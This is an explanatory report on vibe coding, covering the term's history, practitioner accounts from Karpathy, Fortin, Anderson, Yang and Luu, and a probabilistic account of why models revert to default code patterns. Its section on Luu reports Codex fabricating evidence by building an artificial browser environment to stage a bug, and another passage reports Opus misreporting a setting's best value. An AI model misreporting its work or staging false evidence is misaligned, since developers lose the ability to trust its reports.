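# Vibe coding: why language models fall back on their defaults, and when delegating code to them pays

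## What vibe coding is and how coding models produce code

Vibe coding is making software by telling a language model in ordinary words what a program should do, running the code it returns, and asking for changes until the program works. The person reads little or none of the code. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes code the same way it writes other text, by continuing the text it has been given. People who cannot program build small tools this way, and experienced programmers use it for projects they would otherwise have skipped. Developers also complain that models revert to common ways of writing code when the user has asked for something else. They disagree about when delegating the work saves time, and about how much trouble it causes to have code that nobody understands.

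### The term

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described a style in which you "forget that the code even exists". He spoke his requests to Cursor, a code editor with a language model built in, accepted every change without reading it, and pasted error messages back without comment. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. The post drew about 4.5 million views, according to Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues in *Vibe Coding* (2026). Collins English Dictionary made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year for 2025.

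Within weeks, people were using the term for any programming with AI. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected and reserved the term for building software with a model "without reviewing the code it writes". If someone has reviewed the model's code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to another person, Willison counts that as ordinary software development, even if the model wrote every line. He had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments, and he recommended the practice for projects where a bug would hurt nobody. He urged caution around passwords, private data and services that bill by use.

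The boundary of vibe coding has since blurred. In May 2025, Willison (2025) asked whether accepting an editor's suggestion for a single line would now count as vibe coding, and concluded, half joking, that there was no clear boundary. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video of programmers at work. Its only test for vibe coding was that the programmers said they were doing it, and some of them checked the generated code and corrected it by hand. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and arrived at a two-level definition. At the loose level, the developer describes the goal mainly in natural language and a model writes and revises the code. At the strict level, the developer also reduces or skips line-by-line review, and accepts or rejects the result mainly by how it behaves.

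The difference matters in practice. The project behind the programming language Rust, for example, has banned "vibecoded" contributions. The difference also affects how to read research, since a finding about programmers who check every line may not hold for people who check none. From here on, this report uses "vibe coding" in the strict sense of making software by prompting a model and judging the result by how it runs, with little or no reading of the code.

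### One request, from prompt to working page

Suppose somebody asks a model for a web page for logging expenses, with a form for the amount, category and date, and a total for each month. The model returns a file of perhaps two hundred lines. The prompt left most decisions open, such as where to store the entries, which software library to use, if any, and what to do with a blank amount, so the model made them itself. A model's default output is what it produces when the user leaves a choice open.

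The user opens the page, enters 4.50 for coffee and sees a total of 4.50. After a reload the entry is gone, because the code kept it only in the open page's memory. The user reports this, and the next version saves entries in the browser's storage. Now the delete button throws an error. The user pastes the message in, and the third version works.

Siddeeq and colleagues describe this loop as intent, generation, evaluation and refinement. Sarkar and Drosos split it into seven steps: set a goal, prompt, review the code, accept or reject it, test the program, find faults, then refine the prompt or fix the code by hand. In strict vibe coding, the user mostly skips the review, so running the program is the main check.

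Running the code exposes only the faults the user happens to trigger. JavaScript, the language of web pages, treats a bare date such as 2026-12-01 as midnight Greenwich time, when it is still the evening of 30 November in New York. Careless code would record a New Yorker's expenses for the first of the month under the previous month. A user in London would never see the fault, and one in New York would find it only by adding up a month by hand or happening to notice a misplaced entry. A programmer who knows JavaScript might spot it by reading the code.

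Early rounds also influence later ones, an effect Sarkar and Drosos call "context momentum". In one of the videos they watched, a programmer building a currency app asked for historical exchange rates, and the model supplied a picker for a single date. The programmer had wanted a range but didn't object. When the programmer later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the app, the model again wrote code that fetched one date. The programmer blamed the earlier code, which is plausible, but nobody tested this by rerunning the request without that code.

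### How a model writes code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software picks one of them, often with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole program is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

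Here x₁ to xₙ are the program's tokens, and c is the model's entire initial input, including the user's request.

Suppose the model is writing the part of the expense page that adds up a list, and the code so far reads `const total = expenses.` It might give a probability of 0.8 to `reduce`, a usual way to sum a list in JavaScript, and share the remaining 0.2 among everything else (these figures are invented). If the user had asked for a plain loop, that request would be part of c and should make the whole line less likely, though not necessarily impossible. An instruction to a model changes the probabilities, unlike a setting in ordinary software, which switches something on or off. Each token also becomes part of the text that the next one depends on, so once the model has written the first few tokens of a common pattern, it tends to write the rest.

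The model learns these probabilities in training. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict text and code from a very large collection. OpenAI built its 2021 code model, Codex, by training GPT-3 further on 159 gigabytes of Python, filtered from 54 million GitHub repositories (project folders with their history). Michels and colleagues report that Codex solved 28.8 percent of a set of 164 small programming problems with one attempt at each. A model memorises patterns of code that recur in thousands of training files, even if it could not reproduce any one of those files word for word. An output's prior is how probable it is before the model takes the user's particular instruction into account.

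In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks with checkable results. For the checkable tasks they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program checks the attempt, and training makes successful kinds of output more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, jointly credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. A test can establish that the monthly total is right, but somebody has to write a separate check for whether the code follows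 the style the user asked for.

The model can take into account only what fits in its context window, which holds instructions, files, and its own earlier output. GPT-6 Astra's limit is 1.05 million tokens, as Huxiu reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026). At roughly ten tokens a line, that is about 100,000 lines of code, far more than an expense page needs. The image editor Paint.NET has about 700,000 lines, not counting code a model recently added. On a project that size, the model works from only some of the files, so its output can contradict a decision recorded in one of the others.

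### Agents and context files

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to open a file or run a test. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model outputs a statement that the task is finished or a request for the user's help. In *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, Willison (2026) defines agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex by their ability to both write and execute code, which lets them test and correct it without a person directing each turn.

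An agent would probably have caught the failing delete button by itself, since that produced an error message. The expense in the wrong month produces no error message, so the agent could finish without fixing it unless somebody, or the agent itself, had written a test for it.

A new session starts with an empty window, so developers keep standing instructions in a context file, typically named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start. The file usually lists the languages and libraries a project uses and the habits its developers want to avoid. Its text enters the window and shifts the probabilities of the output, as any other instruction does. One programmer in the Sarkar and Drosos videos had adapted a template found online and was frustrated when the model exported a function (made it available to other files) against the file's instructions. Researchers have since measured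 how often agents follow these files.

### Completion, review and not reading

Programmers delegate different amounts of work to machines. Line completion is the oldest form. Visual Basic 5.0 suggested names from a lookup table in 1996, and GitHub Copilot used a language model to generate suggestions in 2021. The programmer has already begun the line and sees the rest before accepting it, so checking takes seconds.

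Delegation means giving a model a whole task. A programmer who delegates with review reads the model's changes before accepting them and can explain what the changes do. Cursor offered this way of working from 2023. In *Vibe engineering*, Willison proposed that title as a name for the careful professional version, and he later settled on "agentic engineering". Vibe coding is delegation without reading the changes. Michels and colleagues cite the extreme case of the developer Peter Steinberger, who ran about a hundred Codex agents at once on one codebase without stopping to read what they wrote.

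A programmer can gradually stop reviewing a model's code without deciding to, even while using the same tool. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admits that he no longer reviews every line, even of production software, because the agent kept getting routine requests right. He compares this to relying on a service built by another team, whose code he would read only if something broke. The comparison bothers him because a team has a reputation to lose and Claude Code does not. He also sees a risk that each time unreviewed code works, he will become more likely to trust the model at the wrong moment.

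### Scale in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method: estimate the human time t for each task, have the model attempt the tasks, and fit a logistic curve to the results. In the standard form,

log-odds of success = a − b log t

where a and b are fitted for each model. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which success and failure are equally likely, so log t = a/b. It measures the size of the job in human hours. How long the agent itself runs is another matter. Someone who wants four successes in five has to settle for shorter tasks, by a factor of 4^(1/b).

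In March 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the test set had few very long tasks and models were already solving most of it. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that called for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who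 found none of them useful.

Everyday work may be harder for models than METR-style estimates of the length of tasks they can complete suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR-style estimates from a general index of model capability, so the ratios do not compare two direct measurements. Even a fraction of that gap would matter to someone deciding what to delegate.

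Willison says that in November 2025 agents became reliable enough for software engineers to use every day. A year later, his own collection of vibe-coded tools had reached 244. In autumn 2026 he gave Claude Opus 5.5 a short prompt for a spot-the-difference game, and it worked for 3 hours and 7 minutes before returning one he found compelling to play. Rick Brewster, who wrote Paint.NET, added 180,000 lines of code written by Claude that he says he could not possibly review, though he did catch and correct bad design decisions. These examples come from enthusiasts and experts, and they do not show how many people use agents. Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed the literature up to September 2026 and found more reports of prototypes than of production software.

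### What each kind of evidence can show

A programmer's account of a project can establish that something happens, and under what circumstances, but not how often. Theory can explain why a model would return to a common pattern and predict when, but experiments are needed to measure whether the effect is large enough to matter. In these experiments, researchers change one instruction and hold the rest fixed, usually on artificial tasks and with models that are soon out of date. Audits count what appears in a model's output over many prompts, which gives frequencies but not causes. The best evidence on working time comes from trials that randomly assign tasks or developers to work with or without AI, though each result is specific to those developers, those tasks and that year's tools. Field records such as change histories and incident reports can show problems that appear months later, but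 they seldom show whether anyone read the code. Interviews help explain why developers delegate, but they are a poor guide to speed because, as Michels and colleagues note, what people report about their own productivity diverges from independent measurements. Siddeeq and colleagues graded the evidence for nine outcomes, including short-term productivity and long-term maintainability, and rated it weak for six, moderate for three and strong for none.

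## What programmers report from their own projects

### Karpathy's nanochat

In October 2025, eight months after coining "vibe coding", Karpathy released nanochat, a program for training a small chatbot from scratch. He had written nearly all of it by hand, with line completion. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Even the inventor of vibe coding says vibe coding can't cut it*, he said he had tried Claude and Codex agents "a few times" and found them "net unhelpful". He suspected that the code was too different from the models' training data.

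Karpathy's program has about 8,000 lines, mostly Python, and covers every step from raw text to a page for chatting with the finished model. A basic training run costs about $100, according to Willison (2025), in *nanochat*. That pays for four hours on a rented machine with eight GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. Karpathy wanted the simplest complete version that people could learn from, so clearly organized code was part of his goal.

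In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that same week, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he explained what had gone wrong. His main example concerns how the eight GPUs share their work. To train a model, a program runs text through it and measures the error of its predictions. It then works backwards through the model to find the gradient, which is how the error would change if each parameter were raised slightly on its own. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A part of the program called the optimizer then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

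With eight GPUs, each one holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text, so each arrives at a different gradient. If every copy followed its own, the machine would soon hold eight different models. The GPUs therefore exchange gradients and all use the average. In the simplest case,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8

θ ← θ − ηg

where g₁ to g₈ are the gradients from the eight GPUs, θ stands for the parameters and η is the size of the step.

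PyTorch, the Python library nanochat is built on, has a ready-made container for this called DistributedDataParallel (DDP). The programmer wraps the model in it, and DDP averages the gradients automatically. During the backward pass, it exchanges the gradients that are ready while the GPUs compute the rest. Karpathy left DDP out because he didn't need it. His own routine synchronises the gradients inside the optimizer's step. A custom routine suits a teaching project because readers can follow the exchange in nanochat's own code.

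The models kept proposing DDP anyway. Karpathy blamed "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things" online, and said the models treated his code as normal code, which it wasn't. Adding DDP might not have broken anything. If his own routine had stayed in place, the second averaging would have taken the mean of eight identical gradients and changed nothing, but the GPUs would have exchanged the gradients twice. Somebody judging nanochat only by the chatbot it produced would not have noticed the extra communication.

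Karpathy also called the models "over-defensive" and said they kept writing nanochat as if it were production software. They added try-catch statements, which let a program handle an error instead of stopping. An online shop needs these, because one customer's malformed order should not take down the site. A training script for a known machine can rely on assumptions, and if one turns out false, the programmer usually wants the run to stop instead of continuing for hours on bad data. The extra statements also make the code longer and harder to follow. The models also called deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers still supply but advise against using. Karpathy could clean all this up, but doing so cancelled out any effort the models had saved him.

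Patel asked why this was so hard when researchers had already published the techniques nanochat uses. Karpathy replied that the models had some knowledge of the techniques but could not fit them to the style and assumptions of his repository. He also found it tedious to describe code in English. If he typed a few letters at the right place in the file, autocomplete usually supplied the rest, because his position already conveyed most of what he wanted.

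### Two parts he did delegate

Karpathy partly vibe-coded nanochat's report generator. He described it as boilerplate, meaning code that differs little between projects, and nothing critical depended on it.

Karpathy also had models help with the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. He had a Python version that he fully understood and wanted a faster one in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. There is plenty of Rust code online for models to learn from, and he had tests. He could check the Rust version without being good at Rust, because both tokenizers should turn the same text into the same tokens, and any difference points to a fault.

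The conditions he names are that similar code is common, that a mistake would do little harm, and that tests exist. He did not need all three at once. A faulty tokenizer would damage everything the chatbot learned, but he could test it. For the report, he seems to have relied on the fact that a mistake would do little harm.

Tests would have helped less with the gradient code. They could easily check that eight GPUs end up with the same average, but Karpathy objected to how the models arranged the code. Unlike the parts of nanochat he delegated, this part was also unusual, had to be exact, and was quick for him to write himself. A few attempts on one project can't show which of these differences mattered.

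### After December 2025

In November 2025 Karpathy did about 80 percent of his coding by hand and 20 percent through agents, and the reverse in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February 2026 he wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reproduced in Willison 2026). The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes his example, a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in English and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

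But the faults Karpathy had described in October persisted. In a January 2026 post, which a reader quoted at length on frontpage, a copy of the Hacker News forum, he complained that models made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking them. They would write a thousand lines where a hundred would do, then cut the code to a hundred as soon as he objected. A user who never reads the code would have kept the long version. The models also changed or deleted comments that had nothing to do with the task. He made "a few simple attempts" to prevent this through his CLAUDE.md file, but they failed. He still called the agents a "net huge improvement", and advised people to watch them closely on any code they cared about.

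In February the researcher Yuchen Jin had agents work overnight to speed up nanochat's training. The agent running Claude Opus 4.6 cut a training run from 174.42 to 171.40 minutes, a gain of 1.7 percent. Karpathy replied that he had tried the same thing and "basically failed". *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), a gu-log blog post with commentary in the voice of a Claude model, gives his reasons second-hand. Some compiler settings speed up training by 1 percent but add 30 minutes of compilation, and he would not rely on a model to mention the added time. Opus once reported 12 as the best value of a setting when its own table of results showed 20. It also broke the style rules in his CLAUDE.md file, though it could list every violation when he asked. He still found the models very useful for well-defined tasks under supervision.

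A month later Karpathy had a version of the task that worked, which he called autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes the set-up. An agent could edit one file of code for training a small language model, each experiment had a fixed time limit, and a single measurement determined whether the change was an improvement. The whole training program was 630 lines long. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster. The other 680 or so failed on the measurement, so nobody needed to read their code to reject them. Willison reports a similar result from Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, who used a variant of the method on Liquid, the company's 20-year-old template software. About 120 experiments made it 53 percent faster on a benchmark, with 974 existing tests to catch anything that broke.

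Newer models may explain part of the difference between February and March, but the task had also changed. The agent no longer had to judge what counted as better.

Karpathy repeatedly asked a model to simplify microGPT, a program that trains a tiny language model in a single file with no outside libraries, and it could not. He told this anecdote in April 2026 at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia, and published an AI-edited transcript that he had checked. In Karpathy (2026), *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he calls some of the working code he gets from agents "bloated, copy-pasted, awkwardly abstracted, brittle". He thought AI companies could fix this but had not yet trained models for it.

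At the same event he described a more serious mistake in MenuGen, his app for illustrating restaurant menus. Users logged in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment service Stripe. The agent's code matched purchases to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for Google and Stripe could pay and receive nothing. A developer testing the app with one address would never have seen the fault. Karpathy wanted a permanent ID for each user, and he thinks people still have to make that kind of decision.

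Karpathy was using agents for most of his work by the time he made these complaints. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him saying of December, in the same talk, "I can't remember the last time I corrected it". He had changed his mind about whether agents were worth using, but his complaints about the style of their code had hardly changed. Some of the reversal may be due to the projects, since in December he was on a break and filling a folder with side projects, whereas he meant nanochat for other people to study.

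Karpathy joined Anthropic, which makes Claude, in May 2026, as Axios reports in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), so he had a conflict of interest when he wrote in June, about Claude Fable 5, that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap". His examples in that post, which Willison also quotes, included dashboards, visualisations and single-use apps. Most of these would have met the conditions he gave in October 2025.

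### Code that is coherent only locally

Karpathy had trouble with nanochat because he wanted something unusual, but other programmers have had trouble with ordinary software. In May 2025 the developer Alberto Fortin described using Claude and Cursor to rewrite an existing system with a programming language (Go) and a database (ClickHouse) that were both new to him. He was working for speed, and had looked at what the system did without reviewing the code. When he did review it, he found the problems that Willison (2025) quotes in *After months of coding with LLMs*. Two files in the same folder did much the same job with differently named methods. One parameter was "WebAPIprovider" in one place and "webApi" in another. Several files redeclared the same method, and the code read one configuration file in different ways. Fortin compared it to the work of ten fairly junior developers who could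 not see one another's work.

Like Karpathy with his tokenizer, Fortin was porting working code to a language he did not know. But he was rewriting a whole system, and a test that compares outputs will not reveal that one parameter has two names. Such duplication causes trouble when somebody later changes only one copy. Fortin went back to writing the plan and the first draft of a function himself, with the model as an assistant.

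David Anderson reports the same pattern from early 2026 in *Some thoughts on LLM coding*. He had vibe-coded a private tool for preparing image data, using Django, a popular Python library for websites. The tool had about six pages that did nearly the same thing: fetch some records, add some information, display the result and process a form. A Django view function, which handles requests for a page, has to deal with visitors both opening the page and submitting the form. One of Anderson's functions handled the form first and exited early, another gave the two cases equal branches, and a third moved the form into a separate helper. These are all normal ways to write a view, and each function made sense by itself, but together they were hard to read, and he felt himself becoming dependent on the model to change anything.

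He asked the model several times to tidy up the code, without success. He suspects that the variation hid what the functions had in common. Anthropic's models struggled to use class-based views, Django's standard feature for sharing code between pages, even when he gave them directions and documentation. He eventually did the job himself in under an hour. His version had a tenth as much code, and he could then easily write more pages of the same kind by hand.

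Anderson's case complicates Karpathy's explanation. Django is among the most common web frameworks, so training data should have been plentiful. That may have helped the model write each page, but pages can be written in several common ways, and the model did not keep to one. Code can therefore lack a consistent design even when each line is typical.

### Steering and testing

In *Read Less, Steer More*, a March 2026 post, longtime PyTorch developer Edward Yang describes coaching junior programmers who used agents. They asked how to get better at reading code, because the agents gave them so much of it. Yang told them to read less and give the model far more exact instructions. If they knew how they wanted something to look, they should make the model write it that way, and if something made no sense, they should make it justify the choice. He recommends treating the model as a very fast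 typist, arguing that nobody minds reading code they have just written.

Despite the advice to "read less", Yang calls vibe coding a trap for anyone who wants to understand each line, and he suggests that beginners spend some time approving every edit by hand. His method would probably have prevented Anderson's six versions of one page, because it has the programmer settle the structure before the second page. But it requires a programmer who knows what to ask for, and it brings back the typing that Karpathy complained about. It also depends on the model doing what the programmer asks. Anderson had told a model many times, with increasing emphasis, to add libraries with `uv add` instead of `pip install`, but it kept using `pip install`.

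Dan Luu relies on testing and is comfortable releasing code that nobody has reviewed. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a small processor company that did not review code by default. About 20 designers and 20 test engineers had roughly a thousand machines generating and running tests around the clock. Most of the tests were randomised, meaning that software produced huge numbers of varied inputs and checked the results. By his account in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, written in mid-2026, Centaur shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year.

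Luu does not think a model's own tests are good enough for this. Developers he knows who care about testing rate the tests models write by default as between worthless and marginally useful. When he asks a model to build a randomised tester, the tester usually finds real bugs within minutes but misses basic kinds of input that a person would include in a hasty first version. Somebody has to tell the model how to vary the inputs and must keep looking for gaps. Luu warns that when agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything the tests do not protect gets worse quickly. Fortin's duplicated methods and inconsistent names would be hard to catch with tests, since they do not make the program give a wrong answer.

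An agent can also produce false evidence for its claims. In 2025 Luu asked Codex which past change to a program had introduced a bug in its user interface. After some impossible answers, it named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when he tried both versions by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to display the failure. He responded by using agents more, and now has several of them check an alleged bug independently, which he says greatly reduces false reports.

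### How much one account can show

These accounts describe faults in enough detail for researchers to look for them elsewhere, but they cannot show how common the faults are. Suppose a model breaks a rule one time in ten. A programmer who gives it 20 tasks where the rule applies has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one violation (1 − 0.9²⁰, if the tasks are independent). If the model broke the rule half the time, a violation would be almost certain. In both cases, the programmer could truthfully write that the model ignores instructions. People are also more likely to publish a striking failure or success than an ordinary result.

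Advice about prompts has the same weakness. Luu tested "caveman mode", a popular instruction that makes a model write tersely to save money. On one programming task with GPT-5.5, the average cost over the first two runs was $12.45 with the instruction and $40.38 without it, a saving of 69 percent. After 50 runs, the saving was 26 percent. The instruction seemed to improve the results on that task and probably made them worse on two others. Someone who tried it only once or twice could easily have misjudged its effects. Anderson thinks that when a programmer adds a sentence to a prompt and the output improves, the improvement is usually due to chance.

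We therefore can't easily tell whether a better prompt would have prevented the failures. Karpathy did not give the wording of his nanochat requests in the interview, so perhaps a clear note about his gradient routine would have been enough. His later experience with Opus makes a simple oversight less likely, because the model could list the style rules it had broken. Anderson's repeated orders about `uv add` also make it less likely. But these reports show only that the wordings each programmer tried failed on the occasions he noticed. Testing whether another wording works better requires running both many times from the same starting files.

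## Why a common pattern can outweigh an instruction

When models kept proposing DDP for nanochat, Karpathy blamed their memory of typical code. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation more narrowly, counting a training text as memorised only if a model predicts it better than it could after learning from all the other texts. A programmer who has read a thousand training scripts can guess much of the next one without having memorised it, and so can a model. The guess becomes a problem when it conflicts with a request for something else.

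### The odds of getting the default

Suppose a model can write a piece of code in two ways: d, the default, and r, the form the user requested. Let i be the instruction. By Bayes' rule,

P(d | i) / P(r | i) = [P(d) / P(r)] × [P(i | d) / P(i | r)]

The left side is the odds of the default once the instruction is in the prompt. P(d) / P(r) is the prior odds, the same ratio with only the instruction left out of the prompt. The last factor is how often an instruction like this accompanies code of the default kind, divided by how often it accompanies code of the requested kind. A clear instruction makes this factor small but is unlikely to make it zero, since public code has plenty of comments that the code below them contradicts.

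In an example with invented numbers, the model writes the default 99 times in 100 without the instruction, so the prior odds of the default are 99 to 1. The instruction is 50 times as likely to accompany the requested form as the default. This reduces the odds to 99/50, or 1.98 to 1, which gives the default a probability of 1.98/2.98, or 66 percent. The programmer still usually gets the default, even though the instruction has raised the probability of the requested form from 1 percent to 34 percent.

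If the instruction favours the request by 1,000 to 1, the default falls to 9 percent. That might be good enough for a single choice. But a rule about naming or error handling applies over and over, and across 20 independent choices the probability of at least one default is

1 − (1 − 0.09)²⁰ ≈ 0.85

To get this down to 5 percent, the instruction would have to favour the request by about 39,000 to 1.

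Real choices are seldom independent, since a model's earlier output influences what it writes next. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that an opening word such as "Let" or "To" could change the structure, length and accuracy of the rest of a model's output. In the extreme case, where the model makes the choice once and repeats it 20 times, only 9 percent of programs contain any defaults, but each of those contains 20. The average is still 1.8 defaults per program, the same as with independent choices. Anderson's Django pages, which came out in several different forms, look closer to independent choices. The calculation also leaves out repairs, though an agent that checks its work may remove a default after writing it.

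Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so it is a useful theory of how models behave only if the same evidence multiplies the odds by roughly the same factor whatever the prior was. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They gave the model up to 128 examples of unusual answers in the prompt, and separately shifted its starting odds by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Adding the logarithm of the prior odds to the logarithm of the evidence's factor predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. Their evidence was examples, though, and a one-line instruction may not have as regular an effect.

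Each further example also counted for less than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) models this in a similar way. Let b be the logarithm of the prior odds against the requested form, and let N examples contribute kNˢ, where k is a positive constant and s lies between 0 and 1. The two forms are equally likely at

N* = (b / k)^(1/s)

When s is one half, doubling b quadruples the number of examples the user needs. A repository that does something unusual in only one place, as nanochat did with its gradients, provides few such examples. A small addition to the prompt can change the outcome a good deal when the number of examples is near N*, but does almost nothing when it is far from N*.

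If this account is right, an instruction should fail more often when the pattern it opposes is more common. Suppose a model usually sums a list with `reduce`, as in the expense page's JavaScript. A request for `reduce` should then almost always succeed, and an equally clear request for a plain loop should succeed less often. In a language where programmers usually write the loop, the request for `reduce` should fail more often.

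### What post-training adds

Reinforcement learning could remove an unwanted default, but whether it does depends on what earns a reward. In the usual set-up, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

maximise E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an output, R(y) is its reward, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. β sets the weight of the penalty. All the probabilities depend on the prompt, which the notation omits.

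At the best π, shifting a little probability from one output to another must leave the objective unchanged. So R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) has the same value for every output, and rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. The reference model's probabilities survive in the result, multiplied by a factor that depends on reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs by taking their ratio:

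π*(d) / π*(r) = [π_ref(d) / π_ref(r)] × exp((R(d) − R(r)) / β)

If both forms pass the tests, they earn the same reward and the exponential equals 1. Odds of 99 to 1 stay at 99 to 1, however small β is. Training on tests shifts probability from broken programs to working ones, but it doesn't reward changing the odds among the working ones.

Differences in reward, by contrast, change the odds exponentially. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 and β is 0.01. An extra 0.046 for the requested form would cancel prior odds of 99 to 1 against it. A small, consistent reward for following the user's style should therefore remove the defaults, provided someone writes a check that detects whether the code follows it. The model must also produce the requested form during training before that form can be rewarded, and a form with a probability of 1 percent will be missing from a batch of eight attempts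 92 percent of the time.

Training can narrow a model's output more than the formula implies, because the formula describes an ideal that the model may be unable to reach. When the model can't reach it, a pass-or-fail reward with a small β pushes the model towards ever fewer of the valid outputs, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Human raters may strengthen the default too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call their tendency to favour familiar text "typicality bias". They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers, choosing pairs in which both answers had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer that a pretrained model considered more probable the more helpful one. *Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as

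R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

and estimates α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(R_true(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the reference model's preferences. Since π_ref already takes the prompt into account, the exponent acts on the odds that remain after the instruction. If γ = 2 and raters find two forms equally useful, those odds are squared. In the illustration, the weaker instruction left odds of 1.98 to 1 in favor of the default. Squaring raises them to 3.9 to 1, and the default's probability rises from 66 to 80 percent. With the stronger instruction, the odds fall from 0.099 to 1 to 0.0098 to 1, and the probability falls from 9 to 1 percent. Sharpening therefore makes a weak instruction fail more often and a strong one succeed more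 often. If raters instead prefer whatever is common, whether or not it suits the request, the default becomes more likely in both cases. HelpSteer measures general helpfulness, so the bias could be larger or smaller for code.

Some defaults may originate in post-training. Several language models overuse a stock story about a man named Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traces it to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. If a coding habit arose in the same way, its frequency on GitHub would not predict it.

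Models trained to follow instructions gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls when asked to choose evenly among several, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). On some prompts, the odds favored one option by over a million to one. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models were more varied than the data they were supposed to match, and that the training stage at which variety shrinks differs between model families.

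### Do tests reward defensive code?

Karpathy complained of needless try-catch statements in nanochat. Models may learn to add them because training rewards code for passing tests. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs a program against its tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or take too long. A reward like that does not depend on how long the code is or how many errors it hides.

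Suppose catching errors saves one program in a hundred from failing and never makes a passing program fail. The defensive version then gets 0.01 more reward on average. With β at 0.002, the formula multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 150. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rare benefit could produce a strong habit when the reward doesn't penalize it.

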